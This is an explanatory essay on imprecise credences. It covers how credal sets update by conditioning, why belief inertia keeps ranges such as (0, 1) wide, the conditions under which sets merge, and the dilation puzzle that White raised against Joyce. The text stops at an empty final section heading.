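# Imprecise credences under conditioning: whether extreme values survive favourable evidence

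## What is an imprecise credence, and how is it updated?

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person has exactly one such number for every proposition she can entertain. Some philosophers and statisticians think that most evidence cannot support such exactness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rise of more than four degrees in global mean surface temperature by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence in such a rise, it is hard to say what would be wrong with 0.75001 or 0.7497. An imprecise credence replaces the single number with a range of numbers, which are the values that a set of probability functions assigns to the proposition.

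Sets of this kind represent ignorance well, but they can make it hard to learn from evidence. When evidence arrives, each function in the set may move towards the truth while the range from lowest to highest stays as wide as before. Suppose that someone's range for "this machine will fail on its next run" starts just above 0 and ends just below 1. If she updates in the usual way, the range can be exactly the same after a thousand runs without a failure. Philosophers disagree about whether she may fix this by removing some functions from the set, and much of that disagreement comes from their different reasons for using a set in the first place.

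### Credence and conditioning

A probability function p assigns every proposition a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to whatever is bound to be true, and where two propositions exclude each other, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate numbers. When a person learns some evidence E and nothing else, the standard rule is that she should condition on it. Her new credence in any proposition X becomes

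p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E),

which is the share of E's probability that falls where X is also true.

Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, describes someone about to run an experiment. She has a credence of 0.2 that the result will be E, 0.5 in a hypothesis H, and 0.9 in H given E. If the result is E, her credence in H should rise to 0.9. These figures also fix the likelihood of the evidence, which is the probability of E if a given hypothesis is true. Her credence in H and E together must be 0.18, so E has a probability of 0.36 if H is true and 0.04 if H is false. E is therefore nine times as likely if H is true as if it is false, and learning E moves her odds on H from even to nine to one. In general, conditioning multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio of the likelihoods.

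### Three urns

Vallinder sets out the case for imprecision in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with an example of three urns, each containing a hundred marbles. The first urn has fifty black and fifty white marbles (the known mix). The second has only black and white marbles, in an undisclosed ratio (the unknown mix). For the third, there is no information about the marbles' colours (the unknown colours). How confident should a person be, for each urn, that a marble drawn at random from it will be black?

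For the known mix the answer is 0.5, because that is the chance. For the unknown mix many people also answer 0.5, using the principle of indifference, which spreads credence equally over the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. For the unknown colours, the principle's answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. It gives black a credence of 1/2 if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English. Nothing about the urn makes one list more correct than the other.

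The philosopher James Joyce thinks that finding the correct list would not help. In Vallinder's account of his argument, it is a mistake to demand any single number when the evidence is so thin. Anyone who settles on 0.5 for the unknown mix, whether from a hunch or from a principle, behaves as if she had information she lacks. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, which argues against imprecise credences, quotes Joyce as calling them "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

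Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose a person has one coin that she knows is fair and has watched land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another of unknown bias that she has never seen tossed. A single number puts her credence in heads at 0.5 for both coins, although she has a good deal of evidence about the first and almost none about the second. Defenders of precise credences can reasonably reply that the difference shows up in how the credences respond to new tosses, since one more head hardly changes her credence about the familiar coin but changes the other a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures the distinction, but points out that it does not explain why she might sensibly prefer to bet on the coin she knows. The reply also does not solve the problem of the urn of unknown colours, because somebody still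 has to choose between 1/2 and 1/11.

Mahtani distinguishes those who merely permit imprecise credences from those, like Joyce, who require them wherever the evidence does not justify anything sharper. The difference matters for learning because someone who is free to be as precise as she likes can start with a narrow range and avoid most of the difficulty, whereas someone who follows Joyce has to start with whatever range the evidence leaves open. Joyce's position is a strong form of evidentialism, the view that belief should reflect the evidence and nothing more, and Vallinder argues that this strong form should be abandoned.

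### Credal sets and their members

A credal set is the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise credence, and each function in it is a member. The members give any particular proposition a range of values. The bottom of that range is the proposition's lower probability and the top is its upper probability. (A range can approach an end without reaching it, as the open range (0, 1) does: it contains every number between 0 and 1 but neither 0 nor 1.)

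Whatever is true of every member is true of the person's state of belief. In Mahtani's example, a person's credence that it will snow in London on a certain New Year's Day covers the range (0.1, 0.4), and her credence in snow on Midsummer's Day covers (0.01, 0.05). Every member assigns a higher probability to snow on New Year's Day, so she is more confident of snow then. But there is no answer to what her exact credence in snow on New Year's Day is, because the members assign it different values.

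For Joyce, the set contains all the functions that are compatible with the evidence and no others. Every member gives black a value of 0.5 for the known mix. For the unknown mix, the members' values range from 0 to 1, since the urn might contain no black marbles or only black ones. The range does not always cover every chance that the evidence leaves open, because evidence can remove members without ruling out any possible chance. Joyce gives the example of a bag of coins of unknown bias, in which for each coin that lands heads with chance v there is another that lands heads with chance 1 − v. Somebody picks a coin at random. Its chance of heads could be anything, but every member that respects the pairing gives heads exactly 0.5, because it puts as much credence on each bias towards heads as on the matching bias towards tails.

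### Updating every member

The usual rule for updating a credal set, memberwise conditioning, applies the ordinary rule to each member separately. If C is the credal set before the evidence, the set afterwards is

C given E = { p( · | E) : p in C and p(E) > 0 }.

The dot stands for any proposition, because conditioning updates each member's values for all propositions at once. The rule requires p(E) > 0 because conditioning divides by p(E). A member that gives E probability zero has no conditional values, so this version of the rule drops it. Vallinder mentions two alternatives. One is to admit only members that give positive probability to everything not already ruled out, so that the case never comes up. The other is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division.

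The rule removes a member only if it gave the evidence probability zero. A member that gave the evidence one chance in a billion stays in the set and counts as much as one that gave it a probability close to one. Within each member, as in ordinary conditioning, hypotheses that predicted the evidence badly lose probability to their rivals, but the rule does not weight the members themselves by how well they predicted it. *Ambiguity Coherence and Performance* examines a proposal called alpha-cut, which keeps credal sets but also discards members that predicted the evidence much worse than the best one did.

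A small example shows the rule at work. A component comes from either a sound batch or a faulty one, and a person's credence that it is sound has the range [0.1, 0.9]. A sound component passes a certain test with probability 0.8, a faulty one with probability 0.08, and all the members agree on those two figures. The component passes. The evidence is ten times likelier if the component is sound, so a member that began at p moves to

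10p / (1 + 9p).

The member at 0.1 rises to about 0.53 and the member at 0.9 to about 0.99. The new range, [0.53, 0.99], is higher and narrower than the old one.

Now let the starting range be (0, 1), with everything else the same. The table gives the values of a few members before and after the test.

| Credence that the component is sound, before | After it passes |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 |
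| 0.1 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 |

Every member has moved up, some of them a long way, yet the range is still (0, 1). For any value r between 0 and 1, a member that ends at r must have started at r / (10 − 9r), which also lies between 0 and 1, so the set already contained that member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the same result for the closed range [0, 1], where the members at exactly 0 and 1 do not move at all. The result does not depend on such dogmatic members, because it also holds for the open range, which contains no member that is certain of anything about the batch. Philosophers call this failure of the range to narrow, however much evidence comes in, belief inertia.

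The table also shows why it helps to distinguish extreme values, which are numbers at or near an end of the range, from extreme members, which are the members that assign them. An extreme value can stay in the range even after every member that originally assigned it has moved away. After the test, the member that started at 0.01 is at 0.092 and is no longer so extreme, but 0.01 is still in the range because a member that started near 0.001 has moved up to it.

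### What the interval leaves out

An interval is a convenient way to describe an imprecise credence, but it only summarises the set. For both the unknown mix and the unknown colours, "the marble is black" has the range [0, 1]. Suppose someone draws a marble and announces that it is not white. For the unknown mix, every member already gave "black or white" probability 1, so any that were certain of white drop out and the rest now give black probability 1. For the unknown colours, the marble might still be red or green, so the range for black remains [0, 1]. The same announcement affects the two identical intervals differently because the sets differed in how they connected black with white.

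Members can also differ in how much the same evidence changes their probabilities, which matters when the evidence is a run of repeated trials. The probability axioms alone barely restrict this. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) gives an example of a function for two coin tosses that satisfies the axioms but makes a second head less likely after a first. If it assigns 0.005 to two heads, 0.005 to two tails and 0.495 to each mixed result, the probability of heads on either toss is 0.5, but after a first head the probability of a second falls to 0.01.

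Beta priors are a much better-behaved family. A beta prior is a distribution over the unknown chance of heads, and two numbers fix it: its mean m, which is also the credence that the next toss will land heads, and its weight s, which is the number of tosses that the prior counts itself as worth. Its density at a chance x is proportional to x^(sm − 1) · (1 − x)^(s(1 − m) − 1), where m lies strictly between 0 and 1 and s is greater than 0. After h heads in n tosses, conditioning turns it into another beta distribution, with weight s + n and mean

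(s·m + h) / (s + n).

Bradley rewrites this as a weighted average of the observed frequency h/n, with weight n/(s + n), and the prior mean m, with weight s/(s + n). When s is small, the observed frequency soon outweighs the prior mean, but when s is large, the average stays close to m until the number of tosses is comparable with s.

Suppose that a coin has landed heads eight times in ten, and that a credal set contains beta priors that all have weight 2, with means that fill the range [0.1, 0.9]. Updating on the tosses raises the lowest mean to (0.2 + 8)/12, and the new range is about [0.68, 0.82]. If the priors all have weight 100 instead, the same ten tosses give a range of about [0.16, 0.89]. Both sets began with the same interval for the next toss, so the difference in how much they narrowed is due only to the weights, which the interval does not record.

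People generally want a credal set to narrow quickly, as it does with the lighter priors. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), describes such narrowing for an unfamiliar object with a side marked A. After a friend's tosses have come up A about half the time, a wide spread of probabilities will narrow towards 50%, given a few assumptions. The narrowing depends heavily on those assumptions. By the law of large numbers, any single beta prior will converge on the true chance if the tosses go on long enough. But if the credal set contains every beta prior, with all means and all weights, its range for the next toss is still (0, 1) after any record of heads and tails, as Bradley notes in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*.

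## Why can extreme values survive favourable evidence?

Joyce's example of belief inertia is a coin of unknown bias. Someone has no evidence about the coin's chance of landing heads, so her credal set contains every distribution over the possible chances. In Vallinder's version of the example, she then watches a thousand tosses, of which 500 land heads. That looks like very strong evidence that the coin is close to fair. Yet her range for heads on the next toss is still (0, 1), as it was before the first toss. Bradley traces the problem back beyond Joyce's 2010 paper to the philosopher Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and the statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

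### A thousand tosses

The beta priors in her set are enough to keep the range at (0, 1), whatever the other members do. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a beta prior with mean m and weight s gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(s·m + 500) / (s + 1000) = 1/2 + (m − 1/2) · s / (s + 1000).

The right-hand side shows that the tosses multiply the prior mean's distance from one half, m − 1/2, by s/(s + 1000), which is always less than 1. So every beta prior whose mean was not already one half now has a mean closer to it. A prior of weight 2 loses almost all of its distance, one of weight 1,000 loses half, and one of weight 1,000,000 loses about a thousandth.

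The table follows five priors that all began with a mean of 0.99. The last column assumes that tosses continue to land heads half the time.

| Prior weight s | Credence in heads after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Tosses needed to come within 0.01 of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5010 | 96 |
| 100 | 0.5445 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.7450 | 48,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9455 | 480,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9895 | 48,000,000 |

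Now take any value r between 0 and 1 and look for a beta prior that gives heads exactly that value after the thousand tosses. Its mean must have been

m = r + (r − 1/2) · 1000 / s.

When s is small, the required mean can fall outside the permitted range, and then no prior of that weight ends at r. As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the required mean approaches r. Since r lies strictly between 0 and 1, so does the required mean once s is large enough. For r = 0.95, any weight above 9,000 is enough. For example, a prior with weight 10,000 and mean 0.995 ends at exactly 0.95. For r = 0.99, the weight must exceed 49,000.

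The same reasoning works for every other record, because (s·m + h)/(s + n) tends to m as s grows while h and n stay fixed. With a longer record, a prior needs more weight for the updated probability to stay near m, but the set contains priors of every weight. This holds even when the record is one-sided. If a machine completes a thousand runs without a failure, a beta prior for failure with weight 20,000 and mean 0.9975 still gives a probability of 0.95 that the next run fails.

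### Weight moves within members, not between them

Within each of these priors, the tosses shift probability between hypotheses about the coin's chance of heads. The prior with weight 10,000 and mean 0.995 starts with nearly all its probability on chances very close to 0.995, and after the tosses nearly all of it is on chances close to 0.95. The probability that the coin is fair rises enormously relative to the other hypotheses, but it starts so low that it is still negligible.

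This prior gave the observed result, exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a probability of less than 1 in 10^500. The beta prior with weight 2 and mean one half spreads its probability evenly over the possible numbers of heads, so it gave the same result a probability of 1 in 1,001. Suppose a person with a precise credence had been undecided between the two priors and had mixed them half and half. Her mixture would be a single probability function. Conditioning on the tosses would multiply the odds between its two components by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the result, leaving the stubborn component with almost no probability.

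If the two priors are separate members of a credal set, there are no odds between them for the evidence to change, so the set still contains both after the tosses. Levi requires a credal set to contain every mixture of its members, but adding the mixtures does not remove the unmixed priors.

The earlier example of a component from a sound or a faulty batch shows the same thing with simpler numbers. A passed test multiplies every member's odds on "sound" by ten. If the range is [0.1, 0.9], the odds run from 1/9 to 9 before the test and from 10/9 to 90 after it. The highest odds are 81 times the lowest in both cases, and further tests never change that ratio. The range of probabilities narrows only because large odds all correspond to probabilities near 1. After three passed tests, the lowest member is at about 0.991 and the highest at about 0.9999. When the range is (0, 1), the ratio between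 two members' odds has no upper limit, and multiplying all the odds by the same number cannot give it one.

### Vacuous, anti-inductive and stubborn

Members other than stubborn priors can also keep a range wide. The vacuous prior, which is the credal set containing every probability function, fails to learn because it imposes no constraints beyond the probability axioms, and these do not connect past tosses with future ones. For any record of tosses and any probability r, some function in the set gives the record a probability of 0.9 and, conditional on that record, gives heads on the next toss a probability of r. This function predicted the record very well and still assigns r to heads afterwards, so its resistance does not come from slow learning or poor forecasting.

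Bradley does not regard this as a defect. He quotes Walley, who called vacuous models "rather trivial" and thought them appropriate for complete ignorance, which is itself a rather trivial state. In Bradley's example, a person knows only that four propositions are called A, B, C and D. If she learns A, she has no basis for changing her credence in B. If she then finds out that A and B are heads on the first and second tosses of a coin, and that C and D are the corresponding tails, she knows that A excludes C and has some reason to treat A as evidence for B. Bradley calls this structured ignorance. It is the usual case, since people nearly always know something about how the propositions they are considering are related.

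His defence limits how even-handed a credal set can be. One attraction of imprecise credences is that they need not favour one list of possibilities over another, whereas the principle of indifference did so with the urn of unknown colours. But according to a theorem that Bradley takes from Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda (2007), only the vacuous prior treats all possibilities alike under every way of rearranging them, so a person who wants to learn has to give up some of that even-handedness.

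Anti-inductive members respond readily to evidence, but in the wrong direction. In its general form, Bradley's two-toss function gives probability ε/2 to two heads, ε/2 to two tails and (1 − ε)/2 to each mixed result. A first head then lowers the probability of a second from 1/2 to ε, which can be arbitrarily small (it was 0.01 in the earlier example). If a credal set contains functions that treat longer runs in the same way, a record of heads will move some of its members towards tails, and the set's range will still include low values for heads however quickly those members respond.

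This pattern is coherent, and for some processes it is correct. If a bag holds one black and one white marble and someone draws both without replacement, a black marble on the first draw makes white certain on the second. The pattern is unreasonable for a coin because we assume that every toss has the same unknown chance x of landing heads and that, given x, the tosses are independent. The probability of two heads is then the average of x² over the person's distribution for x. That average can never be less than the square of the average of x, so a first head can never lower her credence in a second. Bradley notes that, under the same assumption, the probability of one head and one tail is the average of 2x(1 − x), which cannot exceed one half. His anti-inductive function gives this outcome a probability of 0.99, so no distribution over a fixed chance can produce that function.

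A person who makes this assumption about the coin has removed every anti-inductive member, so she no longer has a vacuous prior. She may still have all the beta priors. These form a near-ignorance prior, a credal set that excludes some probability functions but whose range for the propositions of interest is still the whole of (0, 1). Each member eventually converges on the true chance. In the table above, the prior with mean 0.99 needs 48 tosses for every unit of its weight before it comes within 0.01 of one half. Because there is always a heavier prior, no number of tosses is enough to bring all of them that close. The members therefore converge individually (or pointwise) but not uniformly, and a credal set narrows to a point only if its members converge uniformly.

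Bradley turns this into two tests in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*. A credal set is informative about a proposition if, with probability 1, the width of its range after n observations is at most δ(n), where δ(n) stays below 1 once n is large enough. It is strongly informative if δ(n) also falls to zero as n grows. The set of all beta priors fails even the weaker test, because its range for heads always has width 1.

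In the example of the component from a sound or faulty batch, the range of credences stayed at (0, 1) for the same reason. A member that starts with a credence of one in a million that the component is sound needs six passed tests to reach one half, and a member that starts at one in a trillion needs twelve. The range also contains members that start even lower.

A defender of imprecise credences could reply that precise Bayesians face the same problem, since the probability axioms also allow a person to adopt a single, very stubborn prior. Vallinder agrees that inertia is not an objection to credal sets as such, and directs the objection at their combination with Joyce's evidentialism. He still thinks the imprecise view fares worse, for two reasons. A precise Bayesian with a stubborn prior will eventually reach the right answer, whereas the range of the set never narrows. She is also merely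 permitted to adopt such a prior, whereas Joyce's view requires a person to include it in her set unless her evidence excludes it. The second reason is stronger, because eventual convergence is of little use if it takes 48 million tosses. Joyce himself accepted inertia for the coin of unknown bias.

### When a set does narrow

A finite collection of beta priors always narrows, because one of them has the greatest weight, and enough tosses to outweigh that prior are enough for all the others. Statisticians had studied how far this extends to infinite sets, but for a different purpose. They wanted to answer the complaint that Bayesian statistics is too subjective for science because investigators can start from whatever credences they like.

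Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, trace the answer to Leonard Savage. In 1954, Savage considered a finite group of investigators who have different credences over a finite list of hypotheses, though none of them gives any hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They agree on how likely each hypothesis makes each observation, and they all see the same random sample. Savage showed that the probability that they will all concentrate their credence on the true hypothesis approaches 1 as the sample grows. His theorem also applies to a credal set with finitely many members, each taking the place of an investigator.

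Cisewski and colleagues stress that Savage's result has two parts: each investigator approaches certainty about the truth, and the investigators approach agreement with one another. A credal set can satisfy either part without the other. Every beta prior approaches certainty about the coin's chance, yet the set of all beta priors never approaches agreement. Conversely, if every member of a set begins certain that the coin is fair, they all agree on 0.5 and will continue to do so even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. A set's range narrows only if its members move closer to agreement, but a narrow range does not show that they have learned anything.

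In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about agreement, which Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* sets out in detail. The distance between two probability functions is defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one proposition. If two functions agree on which propositions have probability 0, and the shared evidence eventually settles every proposition of interest, then with probability 1 according to both functions, they merge, meaning that the distance between them falls to zero as the evidence comes in.

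Any two beta priors meet this requirement, however slowly they respond to evidence, because both give positive probability to every interval of possible chances. Every pair in the set of all beta priors therefore merges, but the range for heads is still (0, 1), so pairwise merging does not guarantee that the whole set merges.

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld took the step from pairs to sets in 1990, in a paper that also appears in a later collection: Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*. As Stewart and Nielsen state the result, all the members of a credal set merge uniformly, with probability 1, if the set meets four conditions:

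- It is closed, which means that it contains the limit of any sequence of its members that has one.
- It is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members.
- All its members agree on which propositions have probability 0.
- It has finitely many corners, and every other member is a mixture of these.

The technical name for a corner is an extreme point, but a corner need not assign an extreme value to anything. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, each pair of corners merges. There are only finitely many pairs, so after enough evidence the greatest distance between any two corners is as small as one likes. Conditioning turns a mixture of the corners into a mixture of the updated corners, usually in different proportions, and two mixtures cannot be further apart than the two most distant corners. All the other members of the set therefore merge too.

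The set of all beta priors breaks the condition about corners, because no finite list of corners can generate a set that includes every beta prior. If one did, and its corners agreed on which propositions have probability 0, all the beta priors would merge uniformly, and the formula for the thousand tosses shows that they do not. The set is also not convex, since most mixtures of different beta distributions are not beta distributions, but that alone would not stop the result from applying. Stewart and Nielsen point out that the result also covers any set that fits inside a set of the required kind, so one could add the missing mixtures.

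The example of the component from the sound or faulty batch fails a different condition. The open range (0, 1) is not closed, and closing it adds members at exactly 0 and 1, which give probability 0 to possibilities that the other members give positive probability. The range [0.1, 0.9] meets all four conditions and narrows as the tests accumulate. Its set has two corners, at 0.1 and 0.9, and neither gives probability 0 to anything that the other gives positive probability. In this example, the range narrows quickly if the starting values stop short of 0 and 1 by some fixed margin, and otherwise never narrows. A fixed margin is not enough for the coin, where the priors also differ in weight.

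One weaker condition is compactness, which gives weaker results. Under Stewart and Nielsen's measure of distance, a closed set is compact if, for any margin, finitely many members can be chosen so that every other member lies within that margin of one of them. They report that a compact set may fail to merge uniformly with probability 1, although Schervish and Seidenfeld proved weaker forms of merging for such sets. According to the abstract of Kadane and colleagues, the degree of consensus depends on the topology in which the set is compact, that is, on what counts as two functions being close. The set of all beta priors is not compact under Stewart and Nielsen's measure. A sufficiently heavy prior puts nearly all its probability close to its own mean, so one can pick as many priors as one likes that differ from each other by almost 1, and no finite selection comes close to all of them.

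Stewart and Nielsen show that a credal set can also narrow when a person does not learn the evidence for certain. For example, if she glimpses a coin toss in poor light, she may become 90% confident that it landed heads. Jeffrey conditioning covers such cases. It changes her credences in the possible observations but not her credences given each observation. Stewart and Nielsen prove that a credal set which meets Schervish and Seidenfeld's conditions also merges uniformly under this rule, provided that each pair of members satisfies some further conditions. One of these is that each member's expected later credences in the observations equal its present ones.

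### Applying the same update repeatedly

More recent work treats an update rule as a function that takes one credal set and returns another. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study what happens when someone applies the same function repeatedly. Their first theorem concerns continuous rules, for which a small change in the original set makes only a small change in the result. If the space of possibilities is compact, as it always is when there are finitely many possibilities, a continuous rule has at least one fixed set, which it leaves unchanged.

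A set of credences that conditioning leaves unchanged can be wide. For the component, conditioning on a passed test leaves three closed ranges unchanged: the single value 0, the single value 1 and the whole of [0, 1]. An inert credal set is itself stable, so a guarantee that some stable set exists does not rule out belief inertia.

Their convergence theorem requires much more, namely that the rule always brings two different credal sets closer together by a margin the theorem specifies. The rule then has exactly one fixed set, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. Under memberwise conditioning, a set with one member always yields a set with one member, so the only fixed set would have to be a single probability function, and every credal set would narrow towards it. The component rule does not meet the requirement, because it has three fixed sets. Caprio and colleagues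 recognise that priors which are certain of one hypothesis cause this problem, and they exclude them.

They then claim that Bayesian updating brings credal sets closer together, as long as the priors stay away from zero and the likelihoods stay within fixed positive bounds. This is not true in general if closeness is measured by the difference in probability. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under its only rival. Two members of a credal set that begin by giving the first hypothesis 0.01 and 0.02 end at about 0.083 and 0.155, so the gap between them grows from 0.01 to about 0.07. The claim also fails if the gap is measured by the ratio of their odds, because conditioning leaves that ratio unchanged.

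The paper also includes a small simulation with a credal set whose corners are three normal distributions. Their parameters soon stop changing under repeated updating on the same data. This is to be expected, since there are only three corners and the data pull them all towards the same average.

These theorems are also limited in what they can show about learning. In the Bayesian example, the rule stays the same only because each round conditions on the same observations as if they were new. The paper acknowledges that this seldom happens in practice. It suggests a variant in which every round uses the most pessimistic outcome from a fixed class, but this needs an assumption that the paper calls particularly strong. For a sequence of different updates, it says that one has to check case by case whether the credal sets approach a limit at all. A person who receives new evidence each time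 therefore does better to ask whether her credal set meets Schervish and Seidenfeld's conditions.

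## Can evidence make the interval wider?

Conditioning can also widen the range of credences for a proposition, even turning an exact credence into a wide range. Philosophers call this dilation when it happens whichever way the evidence turns out, so that a person can know in advance that her range will widen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi and Seidenfeld reported an example to the statistician I. J. Good after he published a paper on the value of information in 1967. Philosophers took more notice in 2010, when Roger White used dilation to argue that imprecise credences are irrational.

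### White's coin

Topey retells White's puzzle in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Jack has a coin that Mark knows to be fair. Jack knows whether a proposition X is true, but Mark has no idea. Jack paints over the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other. He tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "X" facing up. How confident should Mark now be that it landed heads?

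Before the toss, every member of Mark's credal set assigns heads a probability of 1/2, because he knows the chance of heads. Their probabilities for X range from 0 to 1, and the toss is independent of X under every one of them.

Take a member that gives X a probability of x. The side marked "X" can land facing up in two ways. Either X is true and the coin lands heads, which has a probability of x/2, or X is false and the coin lands tails, which has a probability of (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, whatever x is. Only the first involves heads, so

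p(heads | "X" faces up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If "not X" faces up instead, the same reasoning gives heads a probability of 1 − x.

| Member's probability for X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "X" faces up | Heads, if "not X" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Seeing "X" is good evidence of heads for someone who is confident of X, since Jack put the truth on the heads side, and equally good evidence of tails for someone who is confident that X is false. Mark's set contains members of both kinds, so his range for heads widens from 0.5 to [0, 1]. The same happens if he sees "not X". His range for X stays at [0, 1] in both cases, because no member changes its probability for X.

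The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the credence functions in Mark's set to a group of people who each have a precise credence in X. They all start with a credence of one half in heads and disagree after the toss, but none of them has reasoned badly.

### When dilation happens

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first general conditions for dilation in 1993, and Nielsen and Stewart's *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* restates them. Suppose that exactly one of several results will occur. The results dilate a proposition A if, whichever one we learn, A's lower probability would fall and its upper probability would rise.

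Dilation can happen only if each possible result would raise the probability of A according to some members and lower it according to others. If A is independent of what the person is about to observe according to every member, there is no dilation.

Disagreement of this kind is necessary but not sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with two possible results and a credal set whose corners assign A the values 0.625 and 0.25.

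| | First corner | Second corner | Range for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.625 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.625] |
| After the first result | 0.27 | 0.83 | [0.27, 0.83] |
| After the second result | 0.92 | 0.06 | [0.06, 0.92] |

The corners move in opposite directions each time, but after the first result the bottom of the range is slightly higher than it was, so this is not dilation. The example refutes a general characterisation that Pedersen and Wheeler had proposed. Dilation is guaranteed if, for each result, at least one member that gave A its lowest value goes lower still and at least one that gave A its highest value goes higher. White's puzzle meets this condition. Every member starts at 0.5 for heads, which is both the lowest and the highest value, so it is enough that one member is below 0.5 for X and another is above it.

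Statisticians sometimes analyse data with a set of priors to check how far their conclusions depend on the choice of prior. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that dilation also occurs in some of these models asymptotically, as the amount of data grows without limit.

### White's objection

White relies partly on the intuition that, since Mark knows nothing about X, seeing which label landed facing up tells him nothing about heads. This intuition is weaker than it looks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the label is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in X is exactly one half. If Mark had a precise credence of 0.8 in X, seeing "X" should raise his credence in heads to 0.8. Hart and Titelbaum (2015) argue that the puzzle feels strange because Mark learns a biconditional ("the coin landed heads if and only if X is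 true"), and such evidence has surprising effects on precise credences too.

White's more formal argument, which Topey finds the most compelling, uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. According to this principle, a rational person's credence in a proposition, supposing that her later credence in it will be r, is r. So if Mark knows that he will respond rationally to new evidence and that his credence in heads will then be r, it should be r already. Before the toss, he knows that his range for heads will be [0, 1] whichever label he sees, so by Reflection it should be [0, 1] now. This is absurd, because he knows that the coin is fair.

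Topey argues, for a similar reason, that Mark should not keep his credence in heads at 0.5 and change his credence in X to 0.5 instead. Mark would have to make the same change if he saw "not X", so Reflection would require a credence of 0.5 in X from the start. He would also be treating the toss of a fair coin as evidence about an unrelated proposition.

Dilation also causes trouble for decisions. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with a result of Frank Ramsey and Good, who showed that a precise Bayesian should always be willing to look at free information before deciding. Suppose Mark is offered a bet that pays him $11 if the coin landed heads and loses him $10 if it landed tails. Before he looks at the coin, the expected gain is 50 cents under every member of his set. Afterwards, under a member that gives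 heads a probability of x, it is 21x − 10 dollars, which can be anything from a loss of $10 to a gain of $11. If Mark accepts only bets with a positive expected gain under every member, he will take this one before looking and refuse it after looking, whichever label he sees, so by his present standards he would do better not to look.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce accepts that Mark's credence in heads dilates, calling this "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities". But he denies that Mark ends up in the same state of belief whichever label he sees. Every member of Mark's credal set gives heads the same probability as X if he sees "X", and the same probability as not X if he sees "not X". The interval for heads is [0, 1] in both cases, but the credal sets differ in how their members connect heads with X, which the interval leaves out. So Mark has no single future attitude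 to heads to adopt in advance.

The difference affects which bets Mark can combine to guarantee exactly one win. If he has seen "X", he can pair a bet on heads with a bet on not X. If he has seen "not X", he needs to pair the bet on heads with a bet on X.

Each member also satisfies Reflection. A member that gives X a probability of x expects to see each label with probability 1/2, so its average future probability for heads is

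(1/2) · x + (1/2) · (1 − x) = 1/2,

which is its present probability.

Topey agrees that the two states differ, but denies that they differ in Mark's attitude to heads. He gives an example with precise credences. Mark is trying to remember who came to his party, and his credence that Amanda came is 0.3. Tomorrow a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. After either announcement, his credence that Amanda came will be 0.5. His beliefs about Becky and Carl will depend on which announcement he hears, but he should plainly still move to 0.5 about Amanda now.

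The example differs from the coin puzzle because Mark's credence of 0.3 was incoherent. If he is certain to hear exactly one of the two announcements and his credence will be 0.5 after either, the probability axioms alone require it to be 0.5 now. No member of the credal set in the coin puzzle is incoherent in this way, so the example does not show that anything in Mark's credal set needs correcting.

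Topey's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose, as Joyce holds, that Mark's attitude to heads does depend on the label. After "X" it matches his attitude to X, and after "not X" it matches his attitude to not X. The toss changed neither of those attitudes, so they must have differed from the beginning, even though he had the same evidence about X and not X, namely none.

A defender of Joyce can reply that equal evidence requires Mark to treat X and not X alike, and that his credal set as a whole does so. For every member that gives X a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and exchanging X with not X leaves the set unchanged. I think this reply succeeds, but a defender who relies on it can't treat the interval as a complete description of how confident Mark is of heads. The defender also can't treat the interval's width as a measure of how much evidence Mark has, since after the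 toss he has more evidence and a wider interval.

### Two ways to avoid dilation

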